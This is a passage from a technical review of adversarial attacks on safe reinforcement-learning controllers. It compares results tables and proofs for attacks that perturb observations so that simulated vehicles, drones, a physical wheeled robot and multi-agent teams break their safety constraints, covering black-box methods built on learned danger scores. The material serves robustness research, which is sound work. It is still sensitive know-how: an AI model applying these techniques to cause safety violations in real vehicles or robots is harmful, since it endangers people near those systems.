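The table shows the share of 500 runs that ended in a violation at ε = 0.15. Each run stops at its first violation, so a run with a violation counts only once, however severe the violation is. Without an attack, fewer than 2% of runs on the first two tasks and fewer than 1% on the other two ended in a violation.

| Attack | Source of the target action | Policy in the search | PointGoal | Car-Circle | Electric motor | Bicycle model |
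|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White-box | One-step calculation | Victim | 74.6% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Grey-box, policy known | Trained adversary | Victim | 62.4% | 32.6% | 41.2% | 38.6% |
| Grey-box, transitions known | One-step calculation | Surrogate | 52.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% |
| Black-box | Trained adversary | Surrogate | 38.6% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Adversary trained on lost reward | – | No access to victim | 6.8% | 12.0% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
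| Gradient attack on reward | – | Surrogate | 7.6% | 16.8% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| MAD | – | Surrogate | 11.4% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 20.0% |

The first two rows differ only in how the attacker chooses the target action. Replacing the one-step calculation with the trained adversary lowered the violation rate from 90.4% to 32.6% on Car-Circle and by 5 to 12 percentage points on the other systems. The strongest version of the attack therefore looks only one step ahead. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is suboptimal and suggest calculating whole sequences of harmful actions.

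One step may be enough here because the safety margin changes with every movement, so it shows which action brings the car closer to the boundary. A cost of 0 or 1 is the same for all actions until the car is about to cross. The trained adversary, by contrast, had to learn the dynamics from experience and may have requested actions the victim could not take.

At ε = 0.01, the grey-box version with known transitions did slightly better than the one with a known policy on all four systems. Jiang and colleagues explain that such a small budget can hardly steer the victim to any particular target, so access to its network helps less. However, the largest difference was 2.4 points, which can easily arise by chance in 500 runs.

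Chance could also explain the black-box attack's small lead over the best older attack on Car-Circle, but not its much larger lead on PointGoal.

### Attacks on constrained controllers

Those victims learned from formal specifications. Jiang and colleagues also attacked controllers that four safe RL algorithms had trained under a cost constraint, and added black-box versions of the MC and MR attacks, which used critics that the researchers had trained with PPO-Lagrangian. The violation rates at ε = 0.15 were:

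| Victim | Task | White-box Safety Violation Attack | Black-box Safety Violation Attack | Black-box MC | Black-box MR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal | 72.6% | 19.8% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| CPO | PointGoal | 67.4% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| CVPO | PointGoal | 80.4% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.3% |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal | 71.8% | 27.4% | 41.6% | 29.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Car-Circle | 65.8% | 22.0% | 54.3% | 22.2% |
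| CPO | Car-Circle | 56.4% | 18.4% | 47.6% | 24.0% |
| CVPO | Car-Circle | 55.2% | 17.6% | 47.0% | 24.2% |
| FOCOPS | Car-Circle | 58.8% | 19.2% | 50.4% | 28.1% |

With equal access, MC and MR caused violations in more runs than the Safety Violation Attack in all eight cases, although MR's lead was sometimes negligible. Across all four budgets, MC was ahead in 31 of 32 comparisons. The paper's discussion of these results mentions only the black-box attack's advantage over the three older methods in the previous table. On Car-Circle, black-box MC did slightly better than the grey-box version, which had the victim's network and a trained adversary.

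It is unclear how many runs the MC and MR figures are based on. The number cannot be 500, because rates such as 12.9% and 54.3% would not give a whole number of runs. A different run count would hardly explain gaps of about 30 points on Car-Circle. On this evidence, a short-sighted search with a cost critic can be a better black-box attack than an adversary trained on a reversed specification.

### Does targeting safety guarantee more violations?

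Jiang and colleagues also present a theorem that their attack is more effective at violating safety than attacks that lower the reward. Their victims' reward is the robustness of the whole specification, which is the smaller of the robot's best progress towards the goal so far and its worst safety margin so far.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres outside the goal and 0.5 metres outside a hazard. Then A is −2, B is 0.5, and the reward is −2. If the robot drives 0.3 metres into the hazard, B falls to −0.3, but the reward stays at −2. An attacker trained to lower the reward gains nothing from this violation, while one trained to lower B gains a lot.

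The proof shows that the attacks have different aims, but not that they produce different results. An attack that keeps a robot from its goal may also send it through a hazard, and an attack on the safety margin may find no harmful action within the budget. Jiang and colleagues concede that their attack may not cause a violation in every run, and they base their claim that it causes more violations on experiments.

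The proof starts from a robot that is safe but has not reached its goal, so B is positive, A is negative and the reward equals A. It assumes the reward still equals A during the attack, although an attack can push B below A. If the robot has come within 0.1 metres of the goal, A is −0.1, and driving 0.3 metres into a hazard lowers the reward from −0.1 to −0.3. The reward can't recover because B records the worst margin so far. An adversary that plans ahead to lower the reward could therefore learn to cause violations too.

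The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two black-box adversaries that Jiang and colleagues trained, one on the reversed specification and the other on lost reward. The first caused more violations on PointGoal, Car-Circle and the bicycle model. On the electric motor, the two violation rates were practically equal, at 22.4% and 21.2%.

The adversary trained on lost reward was clearly more effective on a fifth system, where a cart had to balance a pole. In this task, performing poorly is nearly the same as failing. At ε = 0.03, no run met the specification under this adversary, while 54% did under the black-box Safety Violation Attack.

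Jiang and colleagues predict that attacks on reward should work better against controllers trained with a cost penalty, because the attacked quantity then includes the safety cost. Their results support this only on PointGoal, where the adversary trained to reduce the victim's reward caused violations in 6.8% of runs against the victim trained on a formal specification and in 15.2% to 19.0% against the four constrained controllers. On Car-Circle, the rates were 12.0% against the specification-trained victim and 11.4% to 13.6% against the constrained controllers.

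The formula for the Safety Violation Attack in the proof calculates the safety margin from the perturbed observations, which is the same error as in the paper's definition of effectiveness. The white-box algorithm avoids this error by choosing the target action based on its effect on the true next state.

### Forces, altered actions and rival agents

An adversary can also push the victim, alter its commands or control another agent instead of falsifying its observations. The attacker still solves the same kind of decision problem, but with different actions available. Sun and colleagues point out that false observations and altered commands both, in effect, replace the victim's policy. The two attacks differ in which replacements are possible, because an altered command can produce an action that the victim would never choose itself.

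Two early studies set the pattern by rewarding an adversary when its victim failed at its task, with no separate safety cost. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) trained an agent alongside an adversary that acted directly on the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as an agent that could cope with changes in mass, length or friction. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) trained a rival agent whose movements changed what the victim observed.

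*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) adds the safety constraint to this setting. It treats the outside agent as a policy that helps determine the next state and can focus on causing violations. The paper argues that the usual model of uncertainty, a fixed set of possible dynamics, cannot represent an opponent that changes its behaviour in response to the victim's policy.

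*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) gives a bound for a driving agent that has trained against a risk-seeking adversary. If the agent's expected cost is at most κ in the adversary's version of the environment, its cost in the real one is at most

κ + √2 · γ · C_max / (1 − γ)² · √D

where C_max is the largest cost of one step and D is the average KL divergence between the adversary's generated behaviour and a realistic reference. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the factor in front of √D is about 14,000, while the largest possible discounted cost is 100. Even with κ = 0, the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.00005, so it covers only adversaries that behave almost exactly like the reference.

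*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both reward and episode cost for simulated walking robots under a trained physical adversary. The adversary applies limited forces to the robot's torso and tries to make it fall, which ends the episode. Against constrained controllers, the adversary minimises the score that the controller maximises, which is reward minus λ times cost.

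This adversary can succeed without causing any violations of the cost rule. If λ is 2, one violation counts as much as two points of lost reward. If the robot would lose 500 points by falling, the adversary would need to cause more than 250 violations to do better. Eight of the test environments limit the robot's speed, and a fallen robot no longer exceeds the limit, so a successful attack there could even lower the measured safety cost.

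## How well do attacks work without access to the agent?

Training an adversary takes thousands of practice episodes against the victim, and a gradient search requires the victim's network. An attacker who only has recordings of the victim can use neither method directly. Instead, the attacker usually computes false observations on a surrogate policy and feeds them to the victim. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), most such methods train a policy to imitate the victim. The survey also describes Robust Sarsa, which learns the victim's value function from recorded trajectories.

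An attacker can use an imitation of the victim to predict how it will react, but not to tell which reactions are dangerous. In the black-box Safety Violation Attack, that information comes from the formal safety specification, which the attacker is assumed to know. Fan and colleagues drop this assumption and infer what the victim avoids from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour.

### What the attacker has

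The attacker has recordings of the victim's observations and actions when it is not under attack, with 6,000 steps for each Bullet task. The attacker can also run its own policies in a matching environment and collect the task reward. It cannot query the victim or access its parameters, gradients or critics, and it has no labels showing which steps broke the constraint. The true safety cost is used only to evaluate the attack.

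This attacker cannot see inside the controller, but at every step it reads the true observation and can change every coordinate of the controller's input. The matching environment is also a large advantage. Anyone can download a simulated benchmark, but an attacker targeting a commercial vehicle would need a reward function close to the designers' own and either an accurate simulator or a second vehicle.

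Other studies define limited access differently. Yamabe and colleagues call their most restricted attacker "no-box" because it never sees the victim's actions, although it still needs the victim to run during training. With 20 demonstrations, the no-box attack made a simulated robot arm close a window it had been trained to open. The arm earned 4,036 points for closing it, compared with 947 under random noise and 4,543 for a policy trained to close it. The reverse attack mostly failed, scoring 557 out of about 4,500 points. These scores measure how well the victim performed the attacker's task, not safety.

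### Learning a score from safe behaviour

Fan and colleagues use inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a constraint. It trains a score that should be high in states the demonstrator avoids. Their method follows Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, and repeats two steps:

1. **Train a learner.** The learner earns as much task reward as it can while keeping its total score no higher than the demonstrator's.
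2. **Update the score.** The score rises in states that the learners have visited and falls in states that the demonstrator has visited.

On Car-Circle, a learner with no constraint would follow the full circle and leave the strip. The demonstrator almost never does this, so the score rises outside the strip, and the next learner has to stay inside. The attacker ends up with a score and a learner that behaves roughly like the victim, and uses this learner as the surrogate policy.

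The score measures how two sets of states differ, and they may differ for reasons other than safety. Suppose a demonstrator drives at speed 1.0 and the learner at 1.4, under a limit of 1.5. Both are safe, but the score may mark 1.4 as forbidden. Kim and colleagues warn that the problem is ill-posed and that a constraint learned from one task tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. In their maze test, a constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. With demonstrations of all ten tasks, the method recovered roughly the right walls.

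An overcautious score is less of a problem for an attacker than for a designer. A robot that obeyed the false walls could not do its job, but an attacker only needs a direction that eventually leads to a violation. In the speed example, raising the score means driving faster, which will break the limit if the attack budget is large enough. The score would mislead the attacker if it reflected a harmless habit, such as the demonstrator's preference for one side of the strip.

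Some of the inaccuracy may help. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than only those where it has already happened. One such state would be a car at x = 5.9 moving outwards too fast to stop. A score that rises there gives a gradient search a slope to follow before the violation. However, which states make failure inevitable depends on how the vehicle moves, so a score learned on a car with good brakes may be wrong for a car with poor ones.

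An earlier version of the attack paper, *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, contains a theorem that a perturbation which violates the learned constraint also violates the true one, up to a small error. The theorem assumes that the learned constraint is nearly correct for every state and action. Kim and colleagues do not guarantee this, and they point out that if two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, the recordings cannot show which is right. An attack tries to push the victim into such states. The theorem also evaluates the constraint at the false observation instead of the true state. For both reasons, the evidence that the attack works comes from its experiments.

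### Searching through three learned models

The attacker also trains a dynamics model, f̂, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. Writing ĉ for the score and π_L for the surrogate policy, the attack solves

maximise ĉ( f̂(o, π_L(o + δ)) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The surrogate chooses an action based on the false observation, the dynamics model predicts the result, and the score rates that result. In an example with invented numbers, a car is at x = 5.90, the budget is 0.10, and the attacker changes only the position reading.

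1. **Slope of the surrogate.** Outward steering falls by 2 for each unit added to the reading.
2. **Slope of the dynamics model.** The next position moves outwards by 0.05 for each unit of outward steering.
3. **Slope of the score.** The score rises by 4 for each unit of outward movement.
4. **Combined slope.** The product is −2 × 0.05 × 4 = −0.4, so the attacker lowers the reading.
5. **Search.** Each update moves the reading by 0.005, so it reaches the lowest permitted value, 5.80, after 20 of the 25 updates.

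The attacker then sends 5.80 to the real victim. Each update has a fixed size, so only the sign of the combined slope matters. If the victim's steering falls by 1 or 5 per unit, instead of the surrogate's 2, the false reading still turns the car outwards. A surrogate can therefore be quite inaccurate and still produce a good attack. The attack fails when the victim reacts in the opposite direction to the surrogate. The direction of the victim's reaction is harder to predict when the observation has many coordinates and the action has several parts.

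### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked one controller per task, with 50 episodes at each budget. All Bullet episodes last at most 300 steps, including those on the Run tasks, which Liu and colleagues had made shorter. The mean cumulative costs were:

| Task | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.73 (ε = 0.003) | 11.93 (ε = 0.007) |
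| Car-Circle | 1.14 | 80.60 (ε = 0.05) | 124.80 (ε = 0.20) |
| Car-Run | 0.10 | 1.88 (ε = 0.05) | 256.62 (ε = 0.20) |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 8.68 (ε = 0.05) | 256.14 (ε = 0.20) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.16 | 27.18 (ε = 0.01) | 54.82 (ε = 0.05) |

At the largest budget, both Run controllers broke their constraints in about 85% of the steps in a full episode. At still larger budgets, the Drone-Circle totals understate the harm because most episodes end early.

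On Car-Run, the result depended heavily on the budget ε. With ε = 0.05, the attack left the mean cost at 1.88, within the allowance of five violations. With the same ε and full access to similar controllers, Liu and colleagues caused violations in about 92% of steps. This gap suggests that access to the agent matters a great deal when the budget is small.

Overall, the attack beat random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, and both MC and MR in 7.

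### Why the attack fell behind random noise

The three failures against noise were Car-Run at ε = 0.05 and Drone-Run at ε = 0.05 and 0.10. In a separate test at ε = 0.10, Fan and colleagues replaced the surrogate with the victim's own network and left the rest of the attack unchanged, which makes it possible to identify the weak part. They also tried scores trained on shuffled labels, so that the scores could not reflect any difference between demonstrator and learner.

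| Task | Uniform noise | Shuffled score, victim's network | Learned score, surrogate | Learned score, victim's network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Circle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 34.0 | 49.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 128.8 | 83.9 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

The surrogate column comes from the 50-episode experiment and the others from 20 episodes each, so small differences mean little. On Car-Circle, the surrogate worked almost as well as the victim's network. On Drone-Run, it produced only a quarter of the cost. The score and the dynamics model were the same in both cases, so the surrogate must have caused the failure by not reacting to false observations the way the real drone controller did.

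Drone-Run is also unusually sensitive to noise. A search that used the victim's own network but a meaningless score caused less harm than uniform noise, perhaps because noise changes randomly at each step and this disrupts the drone more than a more consistent error does. At ε = 0.20, however, the surrogate attack caused more harm than noise.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment, also found that the choice of substitute matters. On a simulated reaching task, perturbations computed on one agent left three other agents about 76% short of the maximum score, averaged over several budgets, compared with about 55% for perturbations computed on a different agent. An attacker who can't test the attack on the victim has no direct way to know in advance whether the substitute is good.

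### How much the learned score contributes

On all four Bullet tasks, attacks using the learned score caused more violations than the average for the three shuffled scores, by between 20.4 and 183.2 per episode, so the learned score contains useful information about danger. But every attack in this comparison used the victim's network, so the result only shows how much the score helps an attacker with access to that network.

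Fan and colleagues made a second comparison without the victim's network. They replaced the learned score with three simple measures of how far a state lies from the 20 recordings, such as the distance to the nearest recorded states. Attacks based on these measures just make the victim do something unfamiliar. At ε = 0.10, the best of the three caused mean costs of 62.6 on Car-Circle, 32.3 on Car-Run and 17.8 on Drone-Circle, compared with 96.8, 58.5 and 43.2 for the learned score. The learned score did better in 9 of 12 combinations, and the three exceptions were the same ones in which its attack had already done worse than noise.

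Unfamiliar behaviour alone thus accounts for a good part of the damage on Car-Circle, but on Car-Run it did no more damage than uniform noise. The simple measures need only the recordings, but the attack still used the surrogate that Fan and colleagues trained in the matching environment. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do with recordings but no simulator.

### Violations that the reward does not reveal

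On MetaDrive, the largest budget produced 11.93 speeding steps per episode and lowered the reward by about 4%. With the smaller budgets, the speeding was even harder to notice from the reward, which fell by less than 1%, from 256.5 to 255.8 at the middle budget and 254.7 at the smallest. Even at the smallest budget, the car sped in 7.73 steps per episode. It probably keeps earning reward because a car that goes slightly too fast still makes progress along its route.

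The hidden violations may be minor. The cost does not measure how far the car exceeded its 10 km/h limit, and an episode can last 1,001 steps, so 7.73 speeding steps would be less than 1% of a full episode. The result shows that reward is a poor way to detect violations of this constraint, but it does not show that the attack could hide a crash.

Fan and colleagues also cite Drone-Run, where the reward rose from 829.0 to 963.9 as the attack budget and the cost increased. This is weaker evidence, because the same drone earned 1,137 without an attack. Its reward was 27% below normal at the smallest budget and 15% below at the largest, so an operator who knew the normal value would have noticed both drops.

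### Using recordings of a different controller

In the main experiments, the recordings came from the victim itself. An attacker might find it easier to record another safe controller doing the same job. Fan and colleagues tested this with 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, at three budgets per pair. They trained all three models on recordings of one controller and attacked the other.

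In the median case, attacks that used the other controller's recordings produced 1.03 times the cost of attacks that used the victim's own, so the source of the recordings usually made little difference. On Car-Circle, the two costs were always within 12.5 of each other. Fan and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs recordings of some safe policy for the task, but not of the deployed controller. Attacks that used such recordings also worked against many of the victims that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

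Two weak attacks can also give a ratio near 1. The attack beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 combinations with the victim's own recordings, and in 25 with the other controller's recordings. In the main experiment, it beat random noise in 9 of 12 cases on the same four tasks. The controllers in the main experiment may therefore have been easier targets than average, and testing a single controller per task doesn't show how much the results vary.

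On Car-Run, the attack failed when it used the victim's own recordings but worked when it used another controller's. At ε = 0.10, switching recordings raised the mean cost from 4.9 to 102.4 on one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 on another. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of violations on this task, where only 4 to 6 in every 10,000 held-out steps have a cost. However, they report that the switch worked in both directions, so each controller's recordings apparently failed against that controller and worked against the other. Poor recordings alone can't explain this pattern, which may also depend on chance in training the three models or on how well a surrogate happens to match a particular victim.

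All of these pairs shared the same task and physics. Fan and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer to different dynamics, and the work of Qadri and colleagues gives reason to expect that they would transfer less well.

### The trial on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked their small wheeled robot as it drove segments of up to 300 steps on an indoor track. They trained the attacker's models on recorded driving. The dynamics model had a squared prediction error of 0.20 on new data, compared with 0.74 for simply assuming that the next observation would equal the last. With ε = 0.1, the results were:

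| Attack | Network in the search | Segments that ended off the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Largest change in action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Learned score | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Learned score | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Largest change in action | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

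When the attacker had the victim's own network, the attack guided by the learned score did no better than one that changed the action as much as possible. It did better only when the attacker had to rely on the surrogate. Perhaps maximizing the change pushes the robot in directions that cancel out from step to step, while following the score keeps pushing it towards the same kind of state, but the trial did not test this.

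The mean cost of the learned-score attack was about 17 percentage points lower without access to the victim. There were only five segments with access, so a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The trial is also too small to show that access makes no difference.

The order of the runs also weakens the comparison. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends alternating between policies and not telling the evaluator which one is running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot arms, follows this advice by running every policy from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. Gradual changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention then affect all policies about equally. Fan and colleagues spread their runs over four sessions on two days without interleaving them, and an operator judged when the robot had left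 the track.

They therefore treat comparisons within a session as the controlled evidence. The learned score produced a higher mean cost than the other surrogate attacks in all four such comparisons. If the attacks were equally strong, this would happen by chance about one time in 16, so the ranking is less certain than it appears from the pooled figures.

The contrast with normal driving is much stronger. Every session ended with a run without an attack, and the robot stayed on the track in all 20 segments of these runs. A flat battery or a change in the light would have affected those runs too. The robot also stayed on the track in all five noise segments. That result alone is consistent with a true exit rate as high as 45%, but the nine noise segments at twice the budget also produced no exits.

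The attack altered the encoded observation, not the camera's view, so the attacker needed recordings in the same encoding to train its models. Ordinary video of the robot would not have been enough without a copy of the network that compresses the images. An attacker who could only place objects in front of the camera would have to find a physical scene that produces the required encoding, which may not exist. Fan and colleagues leave attacks on visual inputs to future work.

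## What changes when several agents share a safety constraint?

Each attack so far targets a single controller. In a team, a violation can depend on what several agents do at once, so an attacker who deceives only some of them may still make the whole team unsafe. But the other agents still receive accurate observations and may be able to prevent the violation.

### A team with a joint safety cost

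The usual model is the constrained Markov game, a version of the CMDP for several agents. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game in which the agents share one reward, but each has its own safety costs and limits. Each agent chooses its action from its own policy, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. An agent's immediate cost depends only on its own action, so its teammates can affect only its later costs, by changing the state. Zhu and colleagues instead let each agent's cost depend on the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions, and add up these costs to get a team cost.

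Several agents can share control of the same robot. Zhu and colleagues divide a running robot among six agents in one task and a pair of robot hands among six in another. In a third task, six cars cross an intersection without traffic lights.

The attacker perturbs the observations of m randomly chosen agents out of n. It has full access to the policies and critics and sees the whole team's state. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) showed that attackers with access only to the observations can also disrupt a team, but its attacks aimed to stop the agents from collaborating, not to raise a safety cost.

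### Why a joint attack can exceed the sum of its parts

Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars crossing an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Suppose each car independently decides whether to enter, and they collide only if both do. Each normally enters with a probability of 10%, and a false observation raises this to 50%.

| Cars attacked | Car A enters | Car B enters | Collision | Increase |
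|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% | – |
| A only | 50% | 10% | 5% | 4 points |
| B only | 10% | 50% | 5% | 4 points |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% | 24 points |

The separate effects add up to 8 percentage points, but the joint effect is 24. Zhu and colleagues call the difference, here 16 points, non-separable safety coupling.

Coupling can also be negative. Suppose a cyclist is in the junction and the team incurs a cost of 1 if any car enters. Sending in either car alone adds a cost of 1, and sending in both adds only 1, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which is 2.

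Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing the compromised agents' actions jointly is at least as effective as choosing them separately, provided the coupling is not negative. They need this condition only because they compare the joint attack with the sum of the separate effects, which may be impossible to achieve. The best joint attack is never worse than the actual effect of combining the separately chosen actions, whatever the coupling, because a joint search can select that same combination.

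This argument does not explain why their attack should beat MC and MR, the critic-guided attacks of Liu and colleagues. The multi-agent versions of MC and MR also adjust all the perturbations together, using a critic that rates the joint action.

### How unattacked agents can compensate

If the attacker deceives only car A, car B may see A moving and become more cautious. If B lowers its probability of entering from 10% to 2%, the probability of a collision is 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, the same as without an attack. If the attacker deceives both cars, neither can be relied on to compensate for the other. A second compromised agent therefore increases the risk both through its own unsafe actions and because it may no longer compensate for the first agent's.

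*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes such responses in the combat game StarCraft II, where teammates healed an attacked unit or moved to guard it. The Wolfpack attack therefore strikes one agent at random and then targets the teammates predicted to respond most strongly. It changes the agents' actions directly to lower the reward. Zhu and colleagues' attacker cannot switch to the responding agents.

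Zhu and colleagues call the compensating response Cooperative Resistance. They prove that if the team is exactly at its safety limit and the unattacked agents can influence the cost, some response by these agents cancels a small cost increase caused by the compromised agents. The proof assumes that the unattacked agents solve a new optimisation problem for the altered actions. Frozen policies do not, because they act on their own observations and can react to a teammate's mistake only after it has changed those observations. The result therefore shows that compensation is possible, but not that a trained team will provide it.

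### How the MinMax attack works

The MinMax attack of Zhu and colleagues looks for actions that remain harmful after the other agents respond. It chooses target actions for the compromised agents by solving

maximise over a_M, minimise over ν: Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν), subject to ‖ν_j‖₂ ≤ α·σ_j

Here a_M is the list of target actions for the compromised agents, a_U is the list of normal actions of the unattacked agents, and ν is their response. The limit on agent j's response is α times σ_j, the standard deviation of that agent's actions.

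Suppose that the attacker can make a car either enter the junction early or brake in the middle of it, with these invented predicted costs:

| Target action | Other car carries on | Other car responds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enter early | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brake in the junction | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An attacker who ignored the other car's response would make the car enter the junction early, because that action has the highest predicted cost, 0.9. The MinMax attack would make it brake in the junction, because the other car can do less to reduce the resulting cost.

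At each control step, the attack works as follows:

1. **Response.** Starting from the normal actions, it adjusts the unattacked agents' actions to lower the critic's prediction, within the limit.
2. **Target.** It adjusts the compromised agents' actions to raise the prediction, given that response. It then returns to the response and repeats both updates several times.
3. **Observation.** It searches for a perturbation within ε that brings each compromised agent's action as close as possible to its target.

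Attackers had used target actions against teams before MinMax. According to *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), the attack in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first trains a harmful policy and then uses gradients to make the victim follow it. MinMax doesn't need to train a harmful policy, because it calculates its targets from the victim's critic. However, like MC, it assumes that the attack will end after the current step, and it can choose targets that no observation within ε would produce, as the Safety Violation Attack can.

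The attack has two versions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic, so the unattacked agents' modelled response makes the team safer. MinMax-R uses the reward critic in the same formula, so their modelled response lowers the team's reward and does not compensate for the attack in the sense described above. Neither version enforces the stealthiness requirement during the search.

Zhu and colleagues tested the response limit on the intersection task, with one compromised car out of six. The attack caused the most harm with α between 0.04 and 0.06, so the modelled response was at most about 6% of an action's standard deviation. A car that braked hard to avoid a collision would probably exceed this limit. In the same test, the versions that chose target actions first caused more cost than those that didn't. Only one car was compromised, so this gain can't come from coupling between compromised agents.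 At least part of MinMax's advantage therefore comes from searching in two stages.

### Results on a pair of robot hands

In the main experiment, two simulated hands turn two objects around each other. A step has a cost of 1 when one particular finger moves outside its permitted range. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained with four algorithms:

- **MAPPO-Lag** is a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian.
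- **MACPO** updates the agents one after another, each under its own cost constraint.
- **WCMASAC** limits the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall mean.
- **HASAC-Lag** limits the mean cost and learns from stored data.

With ε = 0.06, the mean cumulative costs were:

| Team and its cost without attack | m | Random | MC | MR | MinMax-R | MinMax-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
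| MAPPO-Lag, 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| | 2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 10.7 |
| | 3 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| MACPO, 66.1 | 1 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 106.5 |
| | 2 | 107.2 | 119.3 | 100.4 | 107.7 | 126.4 |
| | 3 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 122.5 | 129.8 |
| WCMASAC, 7.2 | 1 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| | 2 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| | 3 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 26.3 |
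| HASAC-Lag, 26.9 | 1 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| | 2 | 34.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| | 3 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 50.1 | 46.8 |

The MAPPO-Lag results are the clearest evidence of a directed attack, because neither MAD nor random noise caused any cost, even with three compromised agents. With three agents compromised, MinMax-C caused about 15% more cost than MC.

With three compromised agents, the evidence does not establish that MinMax-C raises MACPO's cost more than noise does. The two mean costs differ by only 1, with standard deviations of 41.5 for MinMax-C and 45.9 for noise. Even with 100 independent episodes for each, the standard error of the difference would be about 6. MC caused less cost than noise did.

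The MACPO team may also have been unsafe before the attack. Zhu and colleagues give no cost limit for this task, so their results show how much cost the attacks added but not which teams exceeded their limits. Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of MACPO satisfies its constraints after every update, but the practical version relies on approximations, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) summarises. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that MACPO exceeded its limits in five of six speed-limited running tasks without any attack.

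One of the two MinMax versions caused the highest cost in all 12 rows, but having two versions gives MinMax an extra chance to rank first. MinMax-C alone caused the highest cost in nine rows. Both versions kept the mean reward above its normal level in every row, although sometimes by less than one point. As with MC and MR, the more damaging critic depends on the task. On the running robot, MinMax-R caused the highest cost against all four teams.

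Zhu and colleagues also ran paired tests of MinMax-C against MC and of MinMax-R against MR. All 24 tests favoured MinMax at the 5% level, but they were one-sided, and 7 of the 24 confidence intervals for the difference in cost included zero. The published intervals and p-values are consistent with only five pairs per test. They did not run such tests against random noise.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can create a weakness by making the agents' behaviour more predictable. Their experiments do not test this, because all four teams were trained with safety constraints. Testing it would require comparing them with similar teams trained without constraints.

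### The cost bound for m compromised agents

Zhu and colleagues extend the single-agent bound of Liu and colleagues to a team. For an attack on one step, it is

added cost ≤ 2m²·ε·L_max·c_ind·(p_s + γ / (1 − γ))

L_max measures how sharply the most sensitive agent's policy responds to its observations, and p_s is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state. The product of c_ind and the bracketed term limits how much one agent can change the predicted cost by changing its action. The bound is linear in ε and quadratic in m.

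The m² factor comes from multiplying two limits that each grow linearly with m. False observations can change the distribution of joint actions by at most m·L_max·ε, and changing m actions can change the predicted cost by at most m times the largest effect one agent can have.

The same assumptions give a smaller bound that is only linear in m. Replace the agents' normal policies with their attacked policies one at a time. Each replacement moves a probability of at most L_max·ε and can change the predicted cost by at most the largest effect of one agent. The total is therefore at most m times the product of these two limits. With L_max = 1, ε = 0.05, c_ind = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_s = 0.5, the two bounds are:

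| Compromised agents | Bound of Zhu and colleagues | Replacing one policy at a time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.95 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 39.8 | 9.95 |
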